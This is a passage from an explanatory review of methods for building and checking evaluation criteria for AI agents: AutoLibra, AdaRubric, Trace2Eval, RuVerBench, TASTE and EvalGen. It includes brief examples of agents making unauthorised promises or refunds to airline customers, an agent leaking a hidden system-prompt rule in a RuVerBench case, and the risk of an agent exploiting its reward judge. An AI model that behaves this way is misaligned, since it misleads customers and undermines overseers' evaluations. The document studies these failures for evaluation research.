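Grouping also involves interpretation. The iPhone mistake could equally belong under following instructions, since the agent picked a phone that the task hadn't mentioned. A developer who saw only a low score for "Element Interaction Accuracy" might work on the agent's clicking when the problem was how it read the request.

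Finally, a judge reads each trajectory and gives it +1, −1 or "not applicable" on every metric. For example, a metric about search terms doesn't apply to a task without a search. The agent's score on a metric is the number of +1s divided by the total number of +1s and −1s.

### Coverage and redundancy

To find out whether the metrics reflect what people said, AutoLibra compares the judge's marks with the points in the comments. A mark is any +1 or −1, so "not applicable" doesn't count. GPT-4o looks for the best match for each positive point among the +1s and for each negative point among the −1s, or decides that there is none. Then

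coverage = points with a matching mark / all points

redundancy = marks that match no point / all marks

Suppose an airline has three conversations, each with a supervisor's comment, and four metrics: obeying the policy, explaining clearly, checking the booking details and being polite.

| Supervisor's comment | Policy | Clarity | Checking | Politeness | Points matched | Marks unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
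| "Right to refuse the refund, but the explanation was confusing" | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| "Booked the wrong date without checking" | n/a | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| "Very polite, but asked for the booking number three times" | −1 | +1 | n/a | +1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

Four of the five points in the comments have a match, so coverage is 80%. Six of the judge's ten marks have no match, so redundancy is 60%. The uncovered point is the repeated question, which none of the four metrics measures.

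A real example from WebVoyager scored worse. The task was to find and save a recipe with chicken and quinoa, and the agent saved a slow-cooked chicken stew. The feedback was that the agent had found a recipe efficiently, but that the recipe contained no chicken breast or quinoa. The judge gave two positive marks, for the search and the buttons used, and two negative marks, for choosing the wrong recipe and not meeting the request. Only the complaint about the ingredients matched one of these marks, since the judge had rated the efficiency metric as not applicable. Coverage was therefore 50% and redundancy 75%.

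Across all the comments in that illustration, coverage was 82% and redundancy was again 75%. If each matched point used a different mark, 82% of the points is the same number as 25% of the marks, so the judge gave about 3.3 marks for every point a person made. Much of the redundancy therefore arises because people write short comments while the judge goes through the whole list of metrics.

The redundancy formula counts all unmatched marks the same way, even though they can have different causes. In the recipe example, one of the three unmatched marks was a second complaint about the same bad recipe. Others may be judge errors, things too ordinary to mention, or real faults that the annotator missed.

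### Choosing the number of metrics

AutoLibra generates 20 sets of 4 to 13 metrics each and calculates each set's coverage and redundancy. It keeps the sets whose coverage is within 1% of the highest, then picks the one with the lowest redundancy. If that set has eight metrics, the next round tries sets of six to ten. The search usually settles within three rounds. Zhu and colleagues also tried more elaborate methods, including genetic algorithms, but none did better.

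Coverage stopped rising at 6 to 10 metrics, depending on the tasks. The best coverage was 88% on both sets of web tasks but only 60% on Sotopia, probably because its social situations vary so much. Coverage was less than 5% lower on the 20% of trajectories that the researchers had set aside for validation. The metrics therefore work on new trajectories of the same kind, at least when the same people write the comments.

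Each metric has a definition and examples of good and bad behaviours. Removing the examples lowered coverage by up to 30% on CoGym. With only a definition such as "responds promptly", the judge has to guess how fast is fast enough, while examples can show what users considered prompt.

Neither formula directly penalises vague metrics. A metric called "overall competence" could match most complaints and leave few unmatched marks if the judge gave −1 on it whenever anything went wrong. AutoLibra relies on the grouping prompt to prevent such metrics and on GPT-4o to reject loose matches.

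### How accurate the steps are

AutoLibra uses a language model at every step, so human experts reviewed 40 results per step from each of five task sets. They fully agreed with 95% of the results for splitting comments and linking them to behaviour, 92% of the judge's marks, and 90% of the matches between points and marks. The lowest figure for a single task set was 83%, for matching on WebVoyager, though with only 40 results it could be off by about 12 percentage points in either direction.

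If errors at each step are independent, the chance that all three steps are right is roughly 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.90, or 79%. The reviewers also saw the model's answer before deciding whether they agreed, which tends to produce more agreement than having them label the material from scratch. Most of AutoLibra's metrics concern how an agent worked, and *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that judges agreed with human labels less about this than about whether the agent had succeeded. It attributed the difference to process being more subjective.

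Zhu and colleagues did not check the grouping step, because sorting more than 400 points by hand would have taken too long. They treat high coverage as indirect evidence that the groups are sensible, but this evidence is weak because the iPhone complaint could match a mark under either "Element Interaction Accuracy" or a metric about following instructions.

### Comparison with metrics designed by experts

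CoGym, Sotopia and WebVoyager already had lists of what to measure or how agents fail, so Zhu and colleagues compared these lists with AutoLibra's metrics.

On WebVoyager, the experts put 44% of failures in one category, "navigation stuck". AutoLibra split this into four metrics: recovering from errors, avoiding unnecessary steps, navigating accurately and dealing with barriers to access. These are more useful to a developer, because an agent that repeats failed clicks needs a different fix from one that can't get past a login page. AutoLibra also added metrics for search strategy and the quality of the final answer. The judge found failures in search strategy in 7% of trajectories and in the final answer in 18%.

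AutoLibra missed the experts' category for visual errors, which accounted for 25% of failures. The researchers explain that AutoLibra uses only the agent's behaviour, which doesn't show how the agent interprets an image. A simpler reason may be that the annotators read the trajectories as text, without screenshots, so they had little chance to comment on visual mistakes.

On CoGym, AutoLibra produced nine metrics, which the researchers matched to all five expert categories. Some matches are loose, such as the one between "Interface and User Experience" and "Personalization". The researchers also say the failure rates roughly agree, but for one pair the rates were 24% and 40%.

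AutoLibra recovered only two of Sotopia's seven dimensions chosen by experts, completing goals and being believable. It split believability into three more specific metrics and added others, such as negotiation tactics. Zhu and colleagues argue that the metrics for goals and believability often capture three of the missing dimensions (knowledge, secrets and material benefits). They accept that the remaining two, relationships and social rules, include rare behaviours that AutoLibra doesn't capture. At an airline, unauthorised refunds may also be rare. Experts can include a rare failure because they know it is serious, but AutoLibra can do so only if somebody has commented on it.

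### Adding metrics as the agent changes

As an agent improves, it makes different mistakes, so the original metrics gradually become less informative. AutoLibra therefore repeats the process with new comments. It gives the grouping model the existing metrics, with instructions to keep their definitions unchanged, add new examples to them, and create new metrics only where necessary. Zhu and colleagues compare this to software tests, which programmers keep so that new features don't break old ones. Generating a new set of metrics each time gave equally good coverage, but keeping the old definitions makes scores easier to compare between versions. However, graders' standards can change as they see more outputs, and fixed definitions won't reflect those changes.

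The researchers tried this on Baba Is AI, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. Breaking up the phrase "wall is stop" lets the player walk through walls, and forming "ball is win" lets the player win by touching the ball. The table shows the results over three rounds of improving an agent that runs on GPT-4o. Round 0 is the unmodified agent, and the last column is the agent's success rate in each round on tasks that the researchers hadn't used to create metrics.

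| Round | New metrics | Coverage | Redundancy | Success on unused tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 65% | 58% | 33% |
| 1 | 3 | 83% | 59% | 40% |
| 2 | 1 | 85% | 47% | 44% |
| 3 | 1 | 92% | 59% | 53% |

At first, the agent wandered almost at random, and one of the first metrics measured whether it recognised what it had to do to win. After the first changes, it headed for particular objects but got stuck in loops, and the new comments led to metrics for ignoring irrelevant objects and for building rules. The last metric measured whether it avoided pushing things that can't move.

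### Improving agents with the metrics

The first version of the paper, *AutoLibra* (2025), explains how the researchers made those improvements. In each round, they collected comments on 18 trajectories, three from each of 6 of the game's 40 tasks. Two of the researchers then rewrote the agent's prompt by hand to raise its scores on the metrics, ignoring its success rate. Success on the other 34 tasks rose by 20 percentage points. The gain was the same, from 38% to 58%, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran the agent instead.

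It's hard to tell how much of this came from AutoLibra. The final prompt contained a worked example and detailed instructions for pushing blocks, and the agent received exact coordinates instead of relative positions. The baseline was the unmodified agent, so the experiment doesn't show what the same two people would have achieved by watching the agent's failures and fixing them without AutoLibra. The 34 unused tasks also combine the same few kinds of subgoal, such as breaking a rule or building one.

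The 2026 version replaces the human prompt writers with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also plays the game and runs AutoLibra. People still comment on 18 trajectories before each of three stages. Their comments produced five new metrics in each of the first two stages and one in the third. Within a stage, the model repeatedly reads one trajectory from each of the six tasks, along with the judge's marks, and revises the prompt. Zhu and colleagues report that this improved the success rate on all 40 tasks by 20%, though the model never used success as a target when revising the prompt. For comparison, the same model had scored 50.8% (± 4.6 points) on the game's public leaderboard. This improvement is better evidence for the metrics because no human engineer was adding solutions to the prompt, although the comments may have contained useful hints.

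In the third stage, success dipped as the agent began to overthink. One of the plotted curves shows the highest metric score so far, which can't fall, so a developer following only that curve would have missed the dip.

Results on MiniHack, a dungeon game, were more mixed. Two rounds of manual prompt changes raised success from 0% to 25%, compared with a published baseline of 10%. The metric for moving boulders stayed at 0% throughout, even though AutoLibra had identified the problem and the prompt included more than ten examples of boulders stuck in corners. Another instruction, that the exit was always to the east, was correct for the practice task but wrong for some of the other corridor tasks, where the exit was to the west.

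The 2025 version also tested using the metrics to train a model's weights. The team started with a web agent built on a small Llama model, which earlier researchers had trained on trajectories that a judge labeled successful. In each of three rounds, they collected 18 comments, scored many new trajectories on the resulting metrics, and trained the agent to imitate the top 10%. Its success rate on WebVoyager rose from 34.8% to 39.7%. Choosing the trajectories with a judge that checked only whether the agent had reached its goal produced no significant improvement.

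That test is the most useful of the four because it compares AutoLibra with another way of selecting the same kind of data. But the 4.9-point improvement comes without a margin of error. The average score on the metrics rose by 24 points over the same rounds, so most of the improvement in behaviour, as the judge scored it, did not lead to more completed tasks. Some of it could still be worthwhile, since users benefit from an agent that finishes the same task in fewer steps.

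### Faults that nobody mentions

Coverage and redundancy are both measured against human comments. In the airline example, the judge gave the third conversation −1 for policy. Suppose the agent had politely promised a certificate that the customer wasn't entitled to. The supervisor didn't mention the promise, so the −1 counts as redundant even though it is the most important mark in the table.

This can affect which metrics AutoLibra keeps. Suppose supervisors' comments on 80 conversations make 120 points in total. One set of metrics matches 96 of the points and produces 300 marks, so its coverage is 80% and its redundancy is 68%. A second set adds a metric for forbidden promises, because a supervisor noticed one. The judge finds that promise and ten more that the supervisors missed, and marks the metric as not applicable everywhere else. Coverage rises to 97/120, or 80.8%, and redundancy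 rises to 214/311, or 68.8%. Because the coverages are within 1% of each other, the search picks the first set, which has lower redundancy, and discards the metric that found eleven forbidden promises.

People miss faults in trajectories. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, an expert rechecked 30 trajectories that an earlier project's annotators had marked as successful, and disagreed with the label on 8 of them. In one, the agent was asked to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a mobile screenshot. Faults are easier to miss in long trajectories. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of search agents, failed trajectories averaged 65,100 tokens, or very roughly 50,000 words. Nobody can read that in the five minutes that AutoLibra's annotators needed, although their trajectories were probably shorter.

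*SearchAuditor* also suggests a remedy in its own review process, where Claude Opus 4.6 proposes where the errors are in each trajectory and a person then confirms, corrects or rejects each proposal. A team using AutoLibra could check a sample of unmatched marks this way, starting with the negative ones. A supervisor who saw the ten extra promises would probably want to keep the metric.

Who writes the comments also matters. Apart from those for CoGym, all the comments came from five of the paper's authors, all experts in AI agents, and the researchers say they did not study how annotators' experience affects the metrics. The high coverage on web tasks therefore shows that AutoLibra can reproduce the concerns of those five people. An airline's customers might care more about waiting time, and its lawyers might care more about what the agent promises. On CoGym, the only set with comments from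 real users, the most common failure by far was in responsiveness and efficiency, at 75%.

Another option is to use a program's verdicts as the standard. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) starts from trajectories that a program has marked as successes or failures, and searches for the rubric that best predicts those marks. This method can find useful criteria even for faults that no person noticed. But a rubric fitted to τ-bench's database check is unlikely to penalise a false promise. A supervisor who noticed the promise could supply that criterion in a comment.

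### Comments or ratings

Comments take more effort than ratings. Writing 100 comments at up to five minutes each could take eight hours, while a supervisor who has already read a conversation can give a thumbs up or down in a second. But one comment can suggest a metric, whereas Ryan and colleagues needed about 80 ratings before their results levelled off. A comment can also praise one part of a conversation and criticise another, while a rating combines both judgments into one number.

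Comments are less useful for deciding how much each metric should count. Coverage counts a complaint about a slow reply the same as one about an unauthorised refund, and the web training experiment simply added up the scores on all the metrics. A regression on overall ratings can give some information about which faults matter more. A developer with both comments and ratings could generate metrics from the comments and fit their weights to the ratings, but would still need to set the weight by hand for a serious fault that appears in only one or two rated conversations.

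## Criteria written from the task description, and how well judges apply them

AutoMetrics requires ratings and AutoLibra requires comments, so people must review some of the agent's work before either can be used. AdaRubric, which Liang Ding of the University of Sydney released in March 2026, requires only a description of the task. A language model writes the scoring criteria using its existing knowledge of similar tasks, and a judge then applies them to the agent's trajectories (*ADARUBRIC*, Ding, 2026).

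### How AdaRubric writes and applies criteria

By default, the model writes five criteria, which Ding calls dimensions. For an agent that calls several online services in sequence, suitable dimensions might be choosing the right service, passing it the correct inputs and recovering from errors. The model also weights each dimension and describes what earns each score from 1 to 5. It chooses the weights itself because there are no ratings to fit them to.

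A program checks that the dimensions' names aren't too similar, that the weights add up to 1 and that every score has a description. If a rubric fails, the model tries once more. If the second attempt also fails, the system uses a ready-made template for the domain. All trajectories on the same type of task share one rubric.

The judge scores every step of a trajectory separately on every dimension. It also gives a confidence from 0 to 1, which is meant to be low when a step has little to do with the dimension. The score for a dimension is

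s̄ = Σ wₖcₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here sₖ is the score for step k and cₖ is the confidence. The step weight wₖ rises gradually, so by default the last step counts about 1.65 times as much as the first. The trajectory's total is the weighted sum of its dimension scores.

This formula seems to contain a mistake. Suppose an airline agent takes three steps, and only the last one involves the refund policy. The judge gives that step a 5 with full confidence and the other two a confidence of 0. If the steps have equal weight, the score for policy is 5/3, or 1.67, although the agent did nothing wrong. An appendix to the paper divides by the sum of the confidences instead, which gives 5 and is presumably what Ding intended.

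Scoring each step separately creates another problem, because the judge sees only the agent's reasoning, action and result at that step. For example, GPT-5 offered a customer a certificate "as a Gold member". This would look reasonable to such a judge, because the customer's profile appeared only in a later step.

Ding examined 50 cases in which AdaRubric's score differed from a person's by more than one point. In 32%, AdaRubric gave credit for partial progress on a task where only the final outcome counted, a likely mistake for a judge that sees one step at a time. In 28%, it missed a convention of the website, such as the date format. Confusing page code or error messages explained 24%, and in the other 16% the person was arguably wrong.

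### Filtering out trajectories with one serious fault

A weighted sum can hide a bad failure on one dimension. In Ding's example, a trajectory scores 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning. Its weighted total is 3.8, which passes a threshold of 3.5. AdaRubric's main filter therefore sets a minimum for each dimension, 2.5 by default, and rejects any trajectory that falls below one of them.

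Ding offers a proof that no threshold on the total score could replace separate minimums. The proof assumes the other scores can rise as high as necessary, but they can't go above 5. In the example, reasoning must have a weight of 0.3, so a trajectory with a reasoning score below 3 totals less than 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3, or 4.4. Requiring a total of 4.4 would therefore exclude it. That threshold would also reject a trajectory that scores 4 on everything, so separate minimums are still the better choice.

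For an airline, requiring a minimum score for policy compliance would stop a friendly and efficient conversation from making up for a forbidden refund. For safety-critical tasks, Ding suggests the stricter option of using the lowest score of any step as the dimension's score.

### Agreement with human rankings

Ding tested AdaRubric on WebArena (tasks on websites), ToolBench (chains of calls to online services) and AgentBench (coding, operating-system and database tasks). Ding reports agreement with people as Pearson's r, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Like Kendall's tau, r runs from −1 to 1, but the two can't be compared directly, and r is usually larger for the same data.

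The table compares AdaRubric with GPT-4o, which scored trajectories without a rubric, and with Prometheus, an existing language model fine-tuned to act as a judge. The lower half shows how often a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, completed tasks after training on each judge's scores.

| | WebArena | ToolBench | AgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation with people (r)** | | | |
| AdaRubric with the dimension filter | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
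| AdaRubric without it | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o, no rubric | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Prometheus | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| **Tasks completed after training** | | | |
| AdaRubric with the dimension filter | 27.8% | 37.8% | 34.1% |
| AdaRubric without it | 24.3% | 34.2% | 30.8% |
| Prometheus | 21.0% | 29.3% | 26.4% |
| Before training | 12.3% | 18.4% | 15.2% |

The human rankings cover 300 pairs of trajectories from each benchmark. Ding calls them expert rankings, but says little about the three people who made them. They received written instructions, a transcript of each trajectory and a rubric with scores from 1 to 5. They agreed closely with one another (a kappa above 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The paper doesn't specify which rubric they used. If it was the one AdaRubric generated, some of the agreement between AdaRubric and the annotators came from using the same criteria.

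AdaRubric's 0.15 lead over GPT-4o also overstates how much the new criteria contribute. On WebArena, AdaRubric makes about 40 calls to the judge per trajectory, while the direct method makes one. When Ding gave GPT-4o the same number of calls with a fixed rubric of helpfulness, fluency and safety, r rose from 0.64 to 0.68. AdaRubric without the dimension filter reached an r of 0.71 to 0.75 in different experiments, so the new criteria and the confidence weighting together added 0.03 to 0.07.

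The filter accounts for the rest, but it kept only 61.5% of the pairs. Removing trajectories doesn't make the remaining scores more accurate, so r presumably rose because the filter removed cases that were hard to score. GPT-4o's scores were not filtered this way. A developer selecting training data can discard hard cases, but one who wants to know how often an agent fails needs to score every case.

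For a company with a single agent, the most useful comparison is with a rubric written by hand for the whole domain. On WebArena, such a template reached 0.65, rubrics generated for each task reached 0.72 without confidence weighting, and the full system reached 0.79. An airline with one agent needs only one good rubric, so it might get much of the benefit from an afternoon spent improving the template.

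Five domain experts also rated the rubrics themselves on 60 tasks. On completeness, they gave AdaRubric's rubrics 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.5 for rubrics by experts, 3.7 for the templates and 1.6 for the fixed rubric of helpfulness, safety and fluency. The generated rubrics sometimes missed specialised problems, such as dealing with CAPTCHAs or with limits on how often an agent may call a service. A model given only the information that an agent handles airline bookings could write a sensible dimension about refund rules, but it would miss details such as the airline's free cancellation within 24 hours. Adding the policy to the task description would fix that, but it wouldn't show which mistakes this particular agent tends to make. AutoLibra learns those from comments.

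### Training agents on the scores

To train Qwen2.5-7B, AdaRubric paired trajectories whose total scores differed by at least 0.5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then adjusted the model's weights to make the better trajectory in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The resulting agents completed 6.8 to 8.5 percentage points more tasks than agents trained on scores from Prometheus.

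This is better evidence for AdaRubric than the correlations, because success was determined by the benchmarks' own checks, which AdaRubric could not influence. But the results are reported without margins of error. The success rate on WebArena was 21.7%, 24.3% and 25.2% in three experiments that apparently used the same unfiltered version, so a difference of a few points may not mean much. The results also include no comparison with pairs of one successful and one failed trajectory chosen by the benchmark's check, which would need no judge. The closest baseline, imitating only successful trajectories, reached 16.7%.

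Ding also used the scores directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. After 5,000 attempts, the agent completed 30.2% of WebArena tasks, compared with 23.6% when Prometheus supplied the reward. The success rate was still rising at that point, so there was no sign yet that the agent was exploiting the judge.

### Trace2Eval's criteria, set by experts

*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, November 2026) leaves much more of the work to people. It evaluates coding agents on 129 tasks reconstructed from real requests, and experts chose the criteria and weights. The experts started from the reasons people gave for preferring one program to another and settled on 11 criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2. Accuracy accounts for 50% of the total, code quality for 35% and user experience for 15%.

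The experts weighted each criterion by how much harm a defect would do, not by how often people mentioned it. For example, 10.8% of the written reasons mentioned whether a program's output data was genuine and 26.2% mentioned robustness, but the two criteria have similar weights, 7.5% and 10%. This avoids a weakness of AutoLibra, in which a serious fault counts for little if few people comment on it.

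Shi and colleagues then adjusted the wording in two stages. Two annotators scored the same programs independently, and the team revised the descriptions of each score until the annotators agreed well. A third annotator read both sets of scores and reasons, inspected the programs and set the final reference scores. The judge used the same rubric, but its scores didn't match the reference scores well enough, so the team rewrote its instructions over several rounds without changing the criteria, the weights or the reference scores. The added instructions cover what evidence to inspect, how serious a defect must be to lower the score, and which criterion it belongs under. For robustness, the judge must find out what happens after the program catches an error, since code that silently ignores errors can look careful. For four of the criteria, an agent also runs the program, because reading the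 code can't show whether a button works.

Shi and colleagues report that the judge agreed with the reference 93.0% of the time, almost the same as the human annotators' 92.9%. Two scores count as agreeing if both are zero or both are above zero. If nearly all programs earn at least 1 on a criterion, a judge that never gives a zero will score well.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of agreement:

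kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A judge that gives every program the same score has a kappa of 0, however often that score is right. The judge's kappa, calculated on the exact scores and averaged over the criteria by weight, was 0.173, compared with 0.542 for the annotators. The judge's kappa was 0 for robustness and slightly below 0 for readability.

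The annotators had an advantage because the third annotator saw their scores before setting the reference. It is fairer to compare the raters directly: the two annotators had a kappa of 0.341 with each other, and the judge's average kappa with them was 0.144. Even people found these criteria hard to apply consistently, and the judge did considerably worse. The comparison also appears to use the same 56 programs the team used to revise the instructions, so agreement on new programs could be even lower.

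The judge's comments were nevertheless useful. When models revised their programs in response, their scores rose by an average of 10 percentage points, more than when they simply tried again. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had left a placeholder for a workflow program's interface, and after the feedback it built working pages and forms. But the same rubric guided the revisions and scored them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also had the largest average gain, at 19 points, but 31 of its 129 programs scored lower after revision.

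### Can judges check criteria against long trajectories?

The criteria in Trace2Eval are matters of degree, such as how readable a program is. RuVerBench, a benchmark released in June 2026, tests judges on clearer yes-or-no criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's 2,458 cases. Each case contains an agent's output, one criterion and a human label for whether the output meets it. The outputs are research reports and trajectories of coding agents.

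One example, which the researchers shortened from a real case, resembles a customer-support conversation. An agent has hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention this rule. A user asks for a key, and the agent replies that it can't provide one because the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The criterion is that the agent must not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The judge decided that the agent met this criterion because it refused to reveal the key, but the agent failed it by revealing the rule.

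Two groups of people labelled every case independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers then settled the disagreements by going back to the evidence. The whole process took about 500 hours.

Peng and colleagues measured 18 judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria. The coding agents met 83% of their criteria, so a judge that always answered yes would have an ordinary accuracy of 83% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

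| | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,615 | 843 |
| Average length in tokens | 7,100 | 49,400 |
| Best judge | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Human average | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Internal annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |

The best judges come very close to the human average, and the comparison may be slightly unfair to them. The final labels came from the answers of the two groups of annotators, so a mistake that both groups made counts as correct. On coding trajectories, however, the two groups differed by more than eight points. GPT-5.4 did better than the internal annotators but worse than the hired ones, who had been selected for their accuracy in a trial.

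Cheaper judges do much worse on long trajectories. Qwen3.5-9B scored 88.1 on research reports but 71.6 on coding. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, a strong model, scored only 72.1 on coding criteria about tool use, compared with 83.0 on coding overall. An airline would depend heavily on such criteria. The researchers ran these tests in April and May 2026, and newer models may do better.

The judges made two main kinds of mistake. Sometimes they accepted partial evidence, as when a judge saw a few tests written in the required style and overlooked the repetitive ones. Other times they added requirements that weren't in the criterion, much like the airline judge that rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" as consent. On coding trajectories, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be too lenient. Changing the judge could therefore raise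 or lower an agent's score even if the agent stays the same.

### Batching, wording and voting

Asking a judge about several criteria in one call saves money but can make its judgments less accurate. Peng and colleagues tested this with six models on a fifth of the benchmark. On research reports, the effect ranged from a gain of 2.3 points to a loss of 6.5. On coding trajectories, every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. With five criteria per call, GLM-5.1 fell 35.4 points from its normal score of 80.8, to about the level of guessing. AdaRubric's 40 calls per trajectory are expensive, but asking about one dimension at a time avoids this problem.

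Smaller differences in these experiments are less reliable. A fifth of the coding cases probably include only about 29 unmet criteria, divided among four categories. If each category has seven of them, one extra mistake on an unmet criterion lowers the overall score by nearly two points.

Changing the judge's instructions also had large, inconsistent effects. On coding trajectories, telling the judge to answer yes only when the evidence was explicit and complete raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Developers therefore can't assume that wording that worked for one model will work for another. This is one reason to adjust a judge against experts' scores, a process called judge alignment that a later section describes.

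Majority voting asks the same judge several times and takes the most common answer. If each answer is independently right with probability p, the chance that a majority of three is right is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is 0.90 for p = 0.8, so voting helps, but 0.22 for p = 0.3, so voting makes the result worse. On coding trajectories, five votes added between 0.3 and 4.3 points for five of the six models, and further votes added little. On research reports, voting never added more than 1.2 points.

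The sixth model, GPT-OSS-120B, gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. On about a fifth of the coding criteria, most of its nine answers were wrong. A single answer on these was right only 10.5% of the time, so adding votes made the wrong result more likely. Such consistent errors are also a problem for Ding's advice to use AdaRubric once repeated runs give similar enough scores, because a judge that makes the same mistake every time passes that test.

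Combining votes from different models might work better. The sets of cases that the three leading judges got wrong overlapped by an average of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. Peng and colleagues didn't test a mixed panel, but these figures suggest that one judge could often correct another.

### How errors add up over a whole rubric

An accuracy of 90% sounds high, but a rubric requires many verdicts. If each verdict is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten verdicts on a trajectory are right is

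0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

At 99% accuracy per verdict, the chance that every verdict is correct would be 90%. Real errors probably aren't independent, because a judge that overlooks one tool call may get several related criteria wrong. At 90% accuracy per verdict, this makes a perfect set of verdicts more likely than 35%, but the chance can't exceed 90%.

How much this matters depends on how the developer combines the verdicts. If the developer averages ten equally weighted verdicts, one mistake changes the score by 0.1. If the developer multiplies them, as Cao and colleagues do, an agent that met all ten criteria would receive full marks only 35% of the time.

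When a fault is rare, even an accurate judge can flag more good conversations than bad ones. Suppose 50 of an airline's 1,000 conversations contain a forbidden promise, and the judge is right 90% of the time about both good and bad conversations. It will catch 45 of the 50 promises, but it will also flag 95 of the 950 good conversations. Only 45 of the 140 flagged conversations, or 32%, will contain a real violation. The judge would still save a supervisor a lot of reading, but its flags shouldn't count against an agent without a second check.

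These calculations may be too optimistic for automatically written criteria. People wrote RuVerBench's criteria, and Peng and colleagues removed those that were subjective, combined several conditions or depended on missing information. For example, they rejected a requirement to use the "most up-to-date" information in a task that gave no date. They would probably also have removed AutoMetrics' "Cultural and Local Integration", which is scored from 1 to 5. The agents in RuVerBench also hadn't been trained to satisfy these judges, and such training can make a judge's errors much more common, as a later section explains.

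A developer can apply the same filter to generated criteria by asking two people to label about 20 trajectories on each criterion and rewriting any on which they often disagree.

### Judging the quality of research proposals

Some qualities are harder to reduce to yes-or-no questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which is unrelated to *A Matter of TASTE*, tests whether models, given two proposals for AI safety research, can tell which one experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

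Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time, which is about chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart.

To estimate human accuracy, they took scores for the same proposals from other researchers who hadn't discussed them with that person. These scores implied the same preference 77% of the time, excluding ties. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's preference on 60% of the pairs, and the worst on about 41%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 was only just better than chance and none of the other models was clearly better.

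The models' mistakes were partly systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions in their rubric not to focus on this. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing the question improved accuracy by 17 points, or about three pairs. Examples of researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggested that they often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked.

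A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and the models couldn't search the web. Fable 5 did improve with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest. But the researchers reached 77% within that time limit, so a lack of time doesn't explain why the models did worse.

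Results on other proposals are more favourable. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (October 2026), one AI judge put 80.5% of pairs of proposals in the same order as a human panel, close to the 83.1% for individual human reviewers. It identified the panel's favourite 55% of the time, compared with 70% for people. The study also found that a judge could give scores close to the panel's average but still rank the proposals differently.

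The judges in that study agreed with people most closely on detail and clarity, and less on novelty and feasibility. If support conversations are similar, an airline could rely on a judge to decide whether an explanation was clear, but would still need a supervisor to decide whether an exception to the rules was wise.

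## How graders' criteria change as they grade

AutoMetrics and AutoLibra learn from people's judgments, and researchers test judges against human labels. All of this works best if people know what they want before they start. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found that people partly work out what they want while grading. Graders' standards changed as they looked at more outputs, which the researchers called criteria drift. They noticed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs.

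### How EvalGen chooses checks

EvalGen uses GPT-4 to turn the prompt that produces the outputs into a list of suggested yes-or-no criteria, such as a word limit or a friendly tone. The developer edits the list. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as Python code or as instructions for a judge. Meanwhile, the developer grades some outputs with a thumbs up or down. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the grades, as long as it doesn't fail too many good outputs.

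An output fails a set of checks if it fails any one of them. Two rates measure how well the set matches the grades:

catch rate (C) = bad outputs that fail / all bad outputs

false failure rate (F) = good outputs that fail / all good outputs

Shankar and colleagues call the catch rate "coverage", but it is a different measure from AutoLibra's coverage. EvalGen combines the two rates into one score:

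alignment = 2 × C × (1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

This score is a harmonic mean, which is high only when the checks catch most bad outputs and pass most good ones. Suppose a supervisor grades ten replies from an airline's agent, and EvalGen has three checks: whether the reply follows the refund policy, whether it is short enough, and whether it apologises.

| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
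|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | good | good | good | good | good | good | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Policy check | | | | | | | fail | fail | | |
| Length check | | | | | | fail | | fail | fail | |
| Apology check | | | | fail | fail | | | | | fail |

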